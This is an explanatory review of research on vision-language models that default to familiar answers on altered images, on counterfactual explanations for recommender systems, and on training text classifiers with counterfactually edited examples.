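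### Images that contradict common knowledge

Guessing the obvious answer fails if the picture makes that answer wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models this way. These are large pretrained models that take images and text and answer in text. The researchers had an image generator draw 91 well-known animals and then add a leg to each, which gave 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also altered car and shoe logos, national flags, the pieces on chessboards, the number of rows or columns on game boards, and optical illusions. Their last set contained new grid patterns, each with one cell that didn't fit. People checked the generated pictures and discarded unclear ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

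Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered pictures and 2.12% on the altered animals. Overall, 75.70% of their answers matched the answer that would normally be right. The average accuracy on altered pictures falls to about 11% without the optical illusions, which have yes-or-no questions that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

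People counted the extra legs almost perfectly after two seconds, so the legs are not hard to see. Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to point at objects and count them, was right for 74.36% of the animals. Telling the leading models to rely only on the image raised their overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, had an accuracy of 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals.

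Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and more than halved the share of usual answers, from 75.70% to 35.12%. Recognising the familiar subject therefore seems to trigger the usual answer. But the share of answers that were neither right nor usual rose from about 7% to 27%. So nearly half of the answers that changed from the usual one were still wrong, and difficulty with counting must account for some of these failures.

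Vo and colleagues also examined where information gets lost in a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a linear classifier on the output of its image encoder, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model's accuracy was 49.71%, and it answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. However, the linear classifier may have learned to recognise edited pictures instead of counting legs, because the five-legged animals came from an additional editing step. On plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which contain no editing traces, the linear classifier scored 99.42% and the full model only 65.52%, although rectangles have no usual number that the model could default to.

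Artefacts matter less for the main result. A model that answers "4" for a five-legged dog gives the same answer as for an ordinary dog, so an artefact is unlikely to have produced it.

### Results for models of 2026

Newer models do better on such images but still make the same kind of error. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an ordinary version and one in which a part appears an unusual number of times, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the counts small to make counting easy, and tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8, with four-option questions.

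The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. Humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. When they had to write the number themselves, their accuracy was similar, at 46.8%.

High accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict high accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for 64 to 67% of pictures with parts removed and 22 to 36% of those with parts added. Vo and colleagues had only added legs, and the models they tested almost always missed them, so models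 have probably improved since 2025. The size of the improvement is uncertain because a giraffe with five heads is easier to notice than a dog with five legs.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to make the models count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the animal's name in the question was not what prompted the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images were digitally altered. Letting models reason before answering, which the researchers tried only with four open models, added 3.8 points on average. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off, so those scores may understate what the two models can do with it on.

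## How are counterfactuals used in recommender systems?

A counterfactual explanation of a recommendation describes a change that would have put another item first or taken the recommended one off the list. The change can be to the user's history, as in "without these past purchases, the shop would have shown you something else". The user can act on this kind of explanation, for example by deleting a rating. The change can also be to the item, as in "if this phone had a worse battery, the shop would not have shown it to you". From this the user can learn which of the item's qualities led to the recommendation.

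### Removing past actions

Suppose a user's past actions A, B and C add the following amounts to the scores of two items, X and Y:

| Action | Adds to X | Adds to Y | Adds to X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The system recommends X, which leads Y by 0.2. Without action A, Y leads 0.6 to 0.4, so A alone is a counterfactual explanation. Without action B, X still leads 0.6 to 0.5, and without action C its lead grows. To put Y ahead, one must remove actions that together add more than 0.2 to X's lead. Removing the largest contributors first gives the smallest such set.

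Ranking actions by how much they add to X's score alone works less well. Suppose the user also did D, which adds 0.6 to both items. D is now the largest contributor to X's score, but removing it leaves X's lead at 0.2. A search that starts with the largest contributors to X would list D and A, although removing A alone is enough to change the recommendation.

Real recommenders don't come with such a table, and computing one is most of the work. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) does this exactly for one family of recommenders. These represent users, items, reviews and categories as points in a graph, with links for actions such as buying or rating. An imaginary walker starts at the user and follows links at random, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the user. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there, and the system recommends the highest-scoring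 item that the user hasn't interacted with.

Removing an action deletes a link from the user. This changes every item's score, because the walker keeps returning to the user and then has fewer links to choose from. Trying every combination of deletions is impractical, since a user with 20 actions has more than a million of them. Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that an item's score after any deletion is the product of two factors. One is the same for every item, so it cancels out when we compare X with Y. The sign of the other factor's difference between the items decides which one leads:

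Σ w · (p_X − p_Y), summed over the actions that remain

Here w is the weight of the link to whatever the user acted on, and p_X and p_Y are the scores of X and Y for a walker who starts there. Prince computes these scores in a graph without any of the user's actions, so they stay the same whichever actions it later removes. Each action therefore contributes a fixed amount to the lead, as in the table. For each possible replacement, Prince removes the largest contributors until another item leads, and it then keeps the smallest set of removed actions. The proof shows that no smaller set exists for the replacements considered, but it applies only to recommenders of this family.

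Ghazimatin and colleagues tested Prince on 500 users each from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, choosing replacement items from the top five recommendations. On Amazon, Prince's explanations contained 3.41 actions on average, compared with 4.62 for a method that removes the largest contributors to the recommended item's score and 5.01 for one that repeatedly cuts the shortest path to the item. On Goodreads, the averages were 1.66, 2.19 and 4.37, respectively. Prince always finds the smallest possible set of actions, so these figures show only how much larger the simpler methods' sets are. In one case, Prince explained a recommended pushchair by a high rating for a nursery storage unit, while both simpler methods also listed a men's hair paste.

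The size of an explanation also depends on which items are allowed to replace the top recommendation. On Amazon data, Prince's explanations averaged 5.09 actions when the replacement had to come from the top three recommendations and 1.80 when it could come from the top 20, because with more candidates it is easier to find one that can overtake the first.

### Estimating what a neural recommender would have learned

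A neural recommender stores what it has learned from past actions in its parameters. To find out exactly what it would recommend without an action, one has to retrain it on data without that action, which takes too long to do for every subset. ACCENT, which Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, introduced, estimates the result with an influence function:

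new parameters − old parameters ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

In this formula, z is the removed action and n is the number of actions in the training data. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the parameters move when z is removed. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and the parameters move further where the loss is flatter. To save time, ACCENT assumes that only the parameters representing the user and the items concerned change.

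ACCENT uses the estimated parameters to score the recommended item and a possible replacement, and so measures how much each action adds to the recommended item's lead. It then proceeds as Prince does, trying each of the top five recommendations as a replacement. It estimates the effect of removing several actions by adding up their individual effects, although removing them together may have a different effect.

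Because the method relies on estimates, Tran and colleagues checked its explanations by removing the listed actions and retraining the recommender for each of 452 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. The predicted replacement became the top recommendation for 57.3% of users with a recommender called NCF and for 81.9% with RCF, which also uses information about how films are related. The explanations contained an average of 4.73 actions for NCF and 2.83 for RCF.

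Ranking actions by their influence on the recommended item alone succeeded almost as often, for 54.2% and 80.8% of users, but took 9.08 and 4.85 actions. D in the example illustrates this problem, and ACCENT's main benefit is that it leaves out actions like D. RCF also uses attention weights to determine how much each past film counts towards a prediction. Removing films in order of these weights worked for 73.0% of users and took 9.36 films, so the weights were a poor guide to which films would change the recommendation if removed.

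### The same method with different recommenders

ACCENT's success rate is lower with NCF, probably because it estimates the influence of a set of actions poorly. The typical error was 0.36, slightly more than the spread of the true influences (0.34). With RCF, the error was less than a third of the spread.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how the recommender affects its explanations in *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*. They trained versions of NCF that described each user and film with between 8 and 32 numbers. Larger versions fitted the ratings more closely, and ACCENT was generally worse at explaining versions that fitted closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that a poorly trained recommender has low confidence in its first choice, so removing a few of the user's actions easily changes it. But they measured fit on the training data, and a closer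 fit there doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations.

They also compared ACCENT with their own method, which removes an action and trains the existing model a little longer. On MovieLens, ACCENT succeeded for 54% of users and their method for 10%. They think continued training fails because the model has already learned from the removed action and doesn't forget it. However, they ran ACCENT only on NCF and their method only on another type of recommender, so the difference in success may be due to the recommenders, the explainers or both.

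A more recent test used a variational autoencoder, which takes the user's history as an input, so it can score items for a shortened history without retraining. In this test, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, counted ACCENT as successful if removing at most 50 films pushed the first recommendation out of the top five. Its results across the three studies vary widely:

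| Study | Data | Recommender | Success (%) | Average actions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | MovieLens | NCF | 57.3 | 4.7 |
| Tran and colleagues | MovieLens | RCF | 81.9 | 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | MovieLens | NCF | 54 | 9.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Yelp | NCF | 27 | 11.7 |
| Cahlik and colleagues | MovieLens (larger set) | Variational autoencoder | 99 | 10.4 |

The 99% success rate isn't comparable with the others because the task and the check were different. Even for NCF on MovieLens, the two studies reported explanations of different sizes, although both kept the same number of ratings. A success rate for an explanation method therefore means little without details of the recommender and how it was trained.

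### Making the item worse

*Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces CountER, which explains a recommendation in terms of the item. It needs a recommender that scores items from their aspects, such as a phone's screen, battery and price. Software extracts these aspects from written reviews and estimates how much each user cares about each aspect and how well each item does on it.

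In the CountER paper's example, a user gives the screen a weight of 4, the battery 5 and the price 3. Phone A scores 4.5, 3 and 3 on these aspects, so its total is 18 + 15 + 9 = 42, the highest of all the phones. The screen contributes most to the total, so older methods would use it to explain the recommendation, even though phone A has the worst screen of all the phones. CountER instead finds the aspect whose score needs the smallest reduction for the phone to lose its place. Lowering the battery score from 3 to 2.1 reduces the total to 37.5, which is enough. Getting the same total would require lowering the screen score by 1.125 or the price score by 1.5, so CountER uses the battery as the explanation.

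If δ is the change to each aspect, which can only be zero or negative, CountER solves

minimise Σδ² + γ · (number of aspects changed), subject to new score ≤ score of the first item off the list

Tan and colleagues call the quantity they minimise the explanation's complexity, and the drop in the item's score its strength. γ sets how much each additional aspect adds to the complexity. With a list of five items, they look for the simplest change that lowers the item's score to that of the item in sixth place. In practice, they replace the count of aspects with the sum of the sizes of the changes and turn the condition on the score into a penalty, much as Wachter and colleagues did for loans. The solution may then not lower the score enough, so they check afterwards that the item has left the list.

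On data from Yelp and four Amazon categories, CountER found explanations for 86% to 100% of recommendations when it could change several aspects, using an average of 2.79 aspects. When it could change only one, it found explanations for 63% to 95%. Items at the top of the list needed about 1.6 more aspects than items in fifth place because they had to drop further in the ranking.

Two further tests measure whether the named aspects matter to the recommender. *Necessity* is the share of cases in which the item leaves the list when these aspects are set to zero for every item. *Sufficiency* is the share in which it stays when every other aspect is set to zero. For electronics, CountER scored 97.1% on necessity and 96.2% on sufficiency, compared with 59.5% and 81.7% for the best competing method. Its lead on necessity is partly due to how it chooses aspects, because it searches for those whose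 worsening removes the item, and the test then worsens them further.

Tan and colleagues also compared the explanations with the aspects that users praised in their later reviews. For electronics, a measure combining precision and recall was 25.6% for CountER's single-aspect explanations, 26.9% for the best competing method and 0.5% for random aspects. Restricting CountER to aspects that the user had mentioned before raised its score to 28.3%. They call this evaluation user-oriented, but no users were shown the explanations. A review also describes why a person liked a product, which may not be why the recommender chose it.

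### Comparing two items

The aspect that needs the smallest change to reverse a recommendation may be one on which a rival item does better. Yu and Hu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, give an example in which headphone A scores 42 and headphone B scores 40. CountER names comfort as the reason for recommending A, because lowering A's comfort from 3 to 2.5 reduces its total to 39.5, below B's. But B is more comfortable than A, so comfort can't be a reason to prefer A.

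Yu and Hu's method, CoCountER, swaps aspects between the two items instead of reducing them. Each aspect has a number s between 0 and 1:

A's new value = (1 − s) · A's value + s · B's value

B's new value follows the same rule in reverse. When s is 0, both items keep their own values, and when s is 1, they swap them. The search looks for the smallest sum of s values that reverses the ranking, and the explanation lists the aspects with s above 0.5. Swapping prices is enough to put B ahead, so price explains why the system ranks A above B. When A is compared with headphone C, the explanation is comfort.

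On three Amazon datasets, CoCountER had higher necessity scores than CountER (0.734 compared with 0.511 for electronics, for example), but it recovered fewer of the aspects in users' reviews (recall of 0.157 compared with 0.168 for electronics). CountER's necessity score was far lower here than the 97.1% Tan and colleagues reported. Yu and Hu's electronics data had 877 aspects, compared with 105 in the earlier study, and necessity also depends on how many aspects an explanation names. When Tan and colleagues let CountER name only one aspect, its necessity score for electronics was 65.5%.

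### What users think of the explanations

Recommenders often explain a recommendation by the user's connections to other people, such as "someone you follow bought this". Prince lists only the user's own actions. Ghazimatin and colleagues asked 500 crowd workers to compare the two kinds of explanation for three recommendations. Seventy per cent found explanations based on their own actions more useful, and about three-quarters had concerns about explanations that expose them to other users. The researchers had told them that explanations based on their own actions give users control over their recommendations, which may have influenced the answers.

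In a second study, workers imagined being a shop's customer and rated explanations of 200 recommendations from 1 (not useful) to 3 (completely useful), without comparing the methods directly. Prince averaged 1.91 and the path-based method 1.78. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it wasn't significant for the 154 cases in which Prince named a single action. The comparison also left out cases in which Prince needed a longer list than the path-based method.

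Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested whether people prefer explanations that name films with a large effect on the recommendation. They recruited 400 people and excluded 16. Participants imagined having watched nine popular films, then saw a recommendation, followed by three of the nine films as the reason for it. To measure the effect of those three films, the researchers retrained the recommender without them and calculated how far the best other film was ahead of or behind the recommended one.

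Participants rated the explanation 4.12 out of 5 for helping them understand the recommendation when the three films had the largest effect, and 3.57 when the films had the smallest effect. The measured effect also correlated better than two simpler measures with six of the seven qualities that participants rated. The exception was whether the explanation helped them understand how the system works, which correlated better with the overlap in genre between the films (0.46) than with the measured effect (0.37).

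The survey contained only 12 explanations, so such differences between correlations are weak evidence. But many participants wrote that matching genres made the system easy to understand, which supports this difference. An explanation can therefore seem transparent because it is plausible, even if the films it names had little effect on the recommendation. The study also did not test counterfactual wording, because every explanation used the phrase "because you watched".

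### Long lists and films out of character

Few people would read a list of ten films to learn why a system recommended another. In tests by Cahlik and colleagues, ACCENT gave the shortest lists of seven methods, but only 7% of its successful explanations had fewer than three films. They therefore gave a language model the years and genres of up to 20 films on the list and up to 20 others from the user's history, and asked it for a short description. One result was "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s".

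They score a description in two ways. *Correctness* is the share of the listed films that the description fits, and *informativeness* is that share minus the share of the user's other films that it fits. Classifiers trained on human judgements decide whether a film fits. With ACCENT's lists and the language model Gemma 3 12B, correctness was 0.43 and informativeness 0.16. Further training on pairs of better and worse descriptions raised them to 0.49 and 0.21. After this training, the average description still fitted only about half of the films whose removal would change the recommendation, and it also fitted more than a quarter of the user's other films.

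The summary is easier to read, but it loses the main advantage of a counterfactual, which is that you can check it by running the model. Cahlik and colleagues didn't test whether removing every film that fits a description would change the recommendation. People judged the quality of the text and how well it matched the films, but this doesn't show whether users understand the recommender better.

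Language models can also choose which actions an explanation may mention. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, argue that ACCENT favours popular items because they appear in the training data so often that they influence most predictions. A person who mainly watches obscure films may then get an explanation based on a blockbuster she once saw with friends. Their method uses a language model to describe the user's taste and finds the items whose removal changes this description most. It removes five of these for each MovieLens user, or one for each user in Amazon's video-game data, before ACCENT searches the rest.

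On MovieLens, the popularity of the items in explanations moved closer to that of the user's history, both for people with niche tastes and for fans of blockbusters. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. For niche users on Amazon, the mismatch on one of the two measures rose from 3.83 to 9.13. The share of MovieLens users for whom ACCENT found no explanation rose from 14.6% to 21.2%. The filter can also remove the item the user most needs to see. If one film watched with friends is the reason for a strange recommendation, an explanation that leaves it out suits her taste, but she can't learn from it which rating to delete.

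### Invented histories as training data

Developers can also add changed histories to a recommender's training data as counterfactual samples. They do this mainly for sequential recommendation, in which a model predicts a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Tan and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Data-Augmented Sequential Recommendation* (2021), by Zhenlei Wang and colleagues, as work that uses counterfactuals to improve recommendation accuracy. Its method changes items in real histories and estimates what the user would then have bought. CauseRec, another method from 2021, separates the parts of a history that are indispensable to a user's interests from those that are not. It trains the model to represent the user in nearly the same way when the dispensable parts change, and differently when the indispensable parts do.

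An invented purchase history has no observed next purchase. If a model trained on real histories acts as the teacher and predicts that purchase, its mistakes become training labels. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, describe a well-known story in which shops find that beer and nappies sell together because young fathers buy both. A teacher that has learned this link would predict beer as the next purchase in invented histories containing nappies, whoever the customer is, which would strengthen the link in the training data.

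Xu and colleagues describe a recorded purchase as the product of two unknowns, each 0 or 1: whether the user saw the item and whether she wanted it. A zero in a real purchase history can mean that she didn't want the item or that the shop never showed it to her, and changing past purchases doesn't reveal which.

Both methods from 2021 are designed to handle sparse and noisy histories, and they reportedly improve accuracy on standard recommendation datasets. These gains don't establish robustness, because the test purchases come from the same records as the training purchases. An out-of-distribution test would need a change in what links purchases, such as a shop that starts showing different products or loses most of its young fathers as customers.

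## Does training on edited texts make text classifiers more robust?

Text is a good place to try out counterfactual samples because the person who makes the edit can also supply the correct label. Most people can tell whether an edited film review is now negative, whereas nobody can say what an imaginary customer would have bought next. Training on edited film reviews has made classifiers somewhat more robust, but training on edited sentence pairs has usually helped no more than training on the same number of new, unedited pairs.

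### Reviews with the opposite verdict

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit about 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive, so that each gave the opposite verdict. Workers had to keep the review coherent and change only what the new verdict required. One worker turned the "worst" scene in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by adding quotation marks. The researchers read every edit and rejected about 2%. This left 1,707 original reviews for training and 488 for testing, each with an edited counterpart.

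Editing turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one that still mentions horror. When the originals and edits are combined, the word "horror" therefore occurs about equally often with both labels and no longer helps to predict them. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on either the originals or the edits alone, "horror" and "romantic" were among the words it relied on most. When they trained it on both, these words lost their influence.

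They then tested each classifier on both kinds of review. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, and for BERT, a network that had already learned from a large amount of general text:

| Training data | SVM, originals | SVM, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
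| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

When trained on original reviews, the SVM did no better than chance on the edited ones, while BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points. Both models scored less than two points lower on original reviews when edited reviews were added to their training data instead of the same number of new originals.

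High accuracy on edited test reviews is weak evidence of robustness, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, following the same instructions. The edits also leave detectable traces, since BERT learned to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Tests on other kinds of text are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses. With equal amounts of training data, including edits improved accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

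These test sets did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with four models on balanced test sets. Training on the edited texts helped in all 12 cases, but some of the largest gains shrank. For naive Bayes, another simple word-based classifier, the gain on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7 points to 4.3. BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on tweets and 2.3 on Yelp.

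### Why the edits might help

The 2020 paper also offers an explanation, based on a small linear model. A hidden factor influences both a causal feature and a spurious feature, but only the causal feature affects the label. If the classifier measures the causal feature perfectly, regression gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, because it adds no information. If the measurement is noisy, the spurious feature gets some weight, because it helps predict the causal feature's true value. With every effect and variance set to 1, the weights are 1 for the causal feature and 0 for the spurious one. Adding measurement noise with a variance of 1 to the causal feature changes them to 0.6 and 0.2.

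Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect understanding of a text acts like this noise, which would explain why classifiers use genre even when a review's opinion is clear. Editing produces texts that share the same background but cover both values of the causal feature. The spurious feature then no longer helps predict the causal one, so the classifier gains nothing by using it, however noisy the measurements are.

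This account is testable. If it is right, replacing the words that editors changed with random words before training should make the classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse on other kinds of text. Scrambling the remaining words instead should push it towards the causal features.

An SVM trained on film reviews behaved as predicted. Scrambling the words that editors had changed lowered its accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 on Yelp. Scrambling all the other words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's results matched the prediction less closely. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were scrambled, but it also fell by 13.6 when the unedited words were. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used a network's attention weights or gradients to choose which words to scramble, so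 the editors had apparently identified something that these automatic methods missed.

Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative. It also contains only one causal feature, so in their model an edit can't overlook any.

### Sentence pairs

The 2019 study also covered natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Workers made four edited versions of each pair by changing only the premise or only the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Other workers checked the labels. The training data contained 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

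The edits made one known shortcut less effective, that of predicting the label from the hypothesis alone when the correct label depends on both sentences. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right on 60.2% of original pairs after training on 8,300 original pairs, but on only 44.0% after training on the same number of pairs from the combined data. BERT, which saw both sentences, was right on 64.6% of pairs with edited premises after training on the combined data, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of originals. But its accuracy on original pairs was 4.3 points lower, and Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on pairs from another source.

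Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test by training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on roughly 1,700 original pairs alone, on those originals combined with their edited versions, or on 8,300 unedited pairs. They tested it on MNLI, a dataset whose premises come from ten different sources of text. Adding the edits to the originals improved accuracy, but typical accuracy was no higher than with an equal number of unedited pairs.

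One likely reason is that an edited pair repeats most of its original. The combined data contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the 8,300 unedited pairs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new pair takes a crowd worker about as long as editing an old one. If so, anyone with a fixed budget for training data had no obvious reason to buy edits instead of new pairs.

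### Causal features that the editor leaves alone

Edits may add little because they are repetitive, but they can also do harm. Suppose film reviews contain two causal features, an opinion of the acting and an opinion of the plot, and one spurious feature, the genre. Each is +1 or −1, and in the original data all three equal the label, so positive reviews praise the acting and plot of romances, and negative reviews criticise both in horror films. An editor reverses each verdict by rewriting only the comment on the acting. "Clever plot, superb cast" becomes "clever plot, ruined by the cast", and "dull plot, wooden cast" becomes "dull plot, saved by a wonderful cast".

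| Review | Label | Acting | Plot | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive original | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Its edit | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Negative original | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Its edit | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The opinion of the acting matches the label in every row. The opinion of the plot matches it in two rows and is the opposite in the other two, so its correlation with the label is zero. The genre column is identical to the plot column, so a classifier can't learn from these data that plot matters and genre doesn't. A linear classifier therefore puts all its weight on the acting and ignores both genre, which is spurious, and plot, which is causal.

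This loss lowers accuracy when a new review discusses only the plot. The classifier trained on edits has to guess, so it is right half the time. A classifier trained on the originals alone might instead spread its weight evenly over the three features. If genre no longer has any link with the verdict, plot and genre agree in half of the new reviews, and this classifier is right. In the other half they cancel out and it guesses, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The originals don't guarantee this even spread, since relying on genre alone would fit them just as well. But a classifier trained on them can still learn to use the plot, and the edits remove that possibility. If the editor had rewritten both comments each time, only the genre would have lost its link with the label.

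*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) makes this argument with a linear model in which every feature is the label times a constant, plus noise. If the edits change every causal feature to the value it would have in the other class, training recovers the ideal model, which uses every causal feature and no spurious one. If the edits leave some causal features unchanged, those features look just like spurious ones.

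Joshi and He prove that training on incomplete edits can be worse than training on none when the edited features carry too little of the signal. For example, suppose the causal features together are as informative as the spurious ones, and the edits cover a quarter of the causal signal. On test data where the spurious features have become random, the average squared difference between the model's output and the ideal model's is 0.30 with the incomplete edits and 0.17 with no edits.

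### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He then looked for the same effect in the sentence pairs. They sorted the workers' edits by type, such as replacing a word, inserting words or changing a number. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and their 700 edits, and tested it on several types. The baseline was an equally large set of unedited pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

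| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by more than four points, but reduced accuracy on changes of negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements reduced accuracy the least, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with others. Some of these averages are uncertain because results varied by as much as five points between runs.

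Training on edited examples did not always do harm. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Joshi and He kept most of the original training data and replaced the rest with 683 edited examples. When the edits were word replacements, accuracy rose on all five types of edit they tested.

Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit, even with the total fixed at 1,400 sentence pairs. Adding more data without more variety did not have this effect. Edited pairs gave higher MNLI accuracy than unedited ones in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, but lower accuracy in larger sets. New unedited pairs keep adding new causal features, while workers who edit pairs tend to repeat the same few changes.

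Training on edits also helped less when the starting model was stronger. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edits and 59.7% after training on unedited pairs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% after training on edits and 73.8% after training on unedited pairs. RoBERTa may already pick up causal features that are rare in ordinary data, in which case edits would help it less and could hurt it more.

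These findings suggest two possible reasons why reviews and sentence pairs gave different results. First, to reverse a film review, a worker usually has to change every opinion in it, which is close to a complete edit. In many sentence pairs, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) note, people marked only one or two words as relevant to the label. Second, the review experiments used small training sets, and edits also helped with sentence pairs when the training sets were small. Nobody has separated these two explanations, for example by asking workers to edit only one opinion per review.

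### New spurious features from the editors

A classifier can learn editors' habits, such as inserting "not" as an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise. Among unedited pairs whose hypothesis has a negation word, contradiction was already more common than other labels, and Joshi and He found that the edits made this imbalance worse. They tested RoBERTa on MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Its accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training on edits.

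Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Adding thousands of counterfactual samples to the 1,700 originals lowered the model's accuracy on this test, so it made the model less robust to this change.

The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and the label "follows". Among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, a larger share had this label in the edited data than in the unedited data. RoBERTa scored below 10% with either kind of training data on a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, so the test could not show whether the edits made it rely on them more.

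### Automatic edits

Human edits are expensive (Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on their two datasets), so researchers have tried to automate the work. The 2020 paper tested four style-transfer systems, which rewrite a text to express the opposite sentiment. It reports that training on the originals plus these rewrites often works better than training on the same amount of original data, but this held in only 8 of 48 comparisons, six of them on tweets. Human edits did better than all four systems throughout.

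Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replace single words with their opposites:

1. They train an ordinary classifier and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each word, they look for two sentences with opposite labels that are almost identical apart from that word and its replacement. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" are such a pair. A word that has a close enough match counts as causal.
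3. They replace every causal word in a training text with an antonym from a dictionary and reverse the label.

For film reviews, step 2 selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them were causal. Training on edited texts made a book-review classifier rely less on the word "free". Negative reviews often mention that a book was free, so the word started with a weight of −1.41. The weight shrank to −0.92 once the training data paired "a free book that sounded boring" with the edited version "a free book that sounded interesting", labeled positive.

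Wang and Culotta used the same 1,707 reviews as Kaushik and colleagues and tested on the same human edits, with these results (accuracy in per cent):

| Samples added to the originals | Original reviews | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonyms for words the method selected | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonyms for 282 words that people selected | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 |

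Using a list of fewer than 300 words worked nearly as well as using 1,707 human-edited reviews, and cost far less. The gain did not come mainly from having more data, because cutting the augmented sets to the size of the original one changed accuracy by less than four points. Unlike the human edits, though, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. The human-edited reviews also suit this method well, because much of the editing consisted of swapping one opinion word for its opposite. Wang and Culotta did not test whether their classifiers did better on tweets or on reviews of other products.

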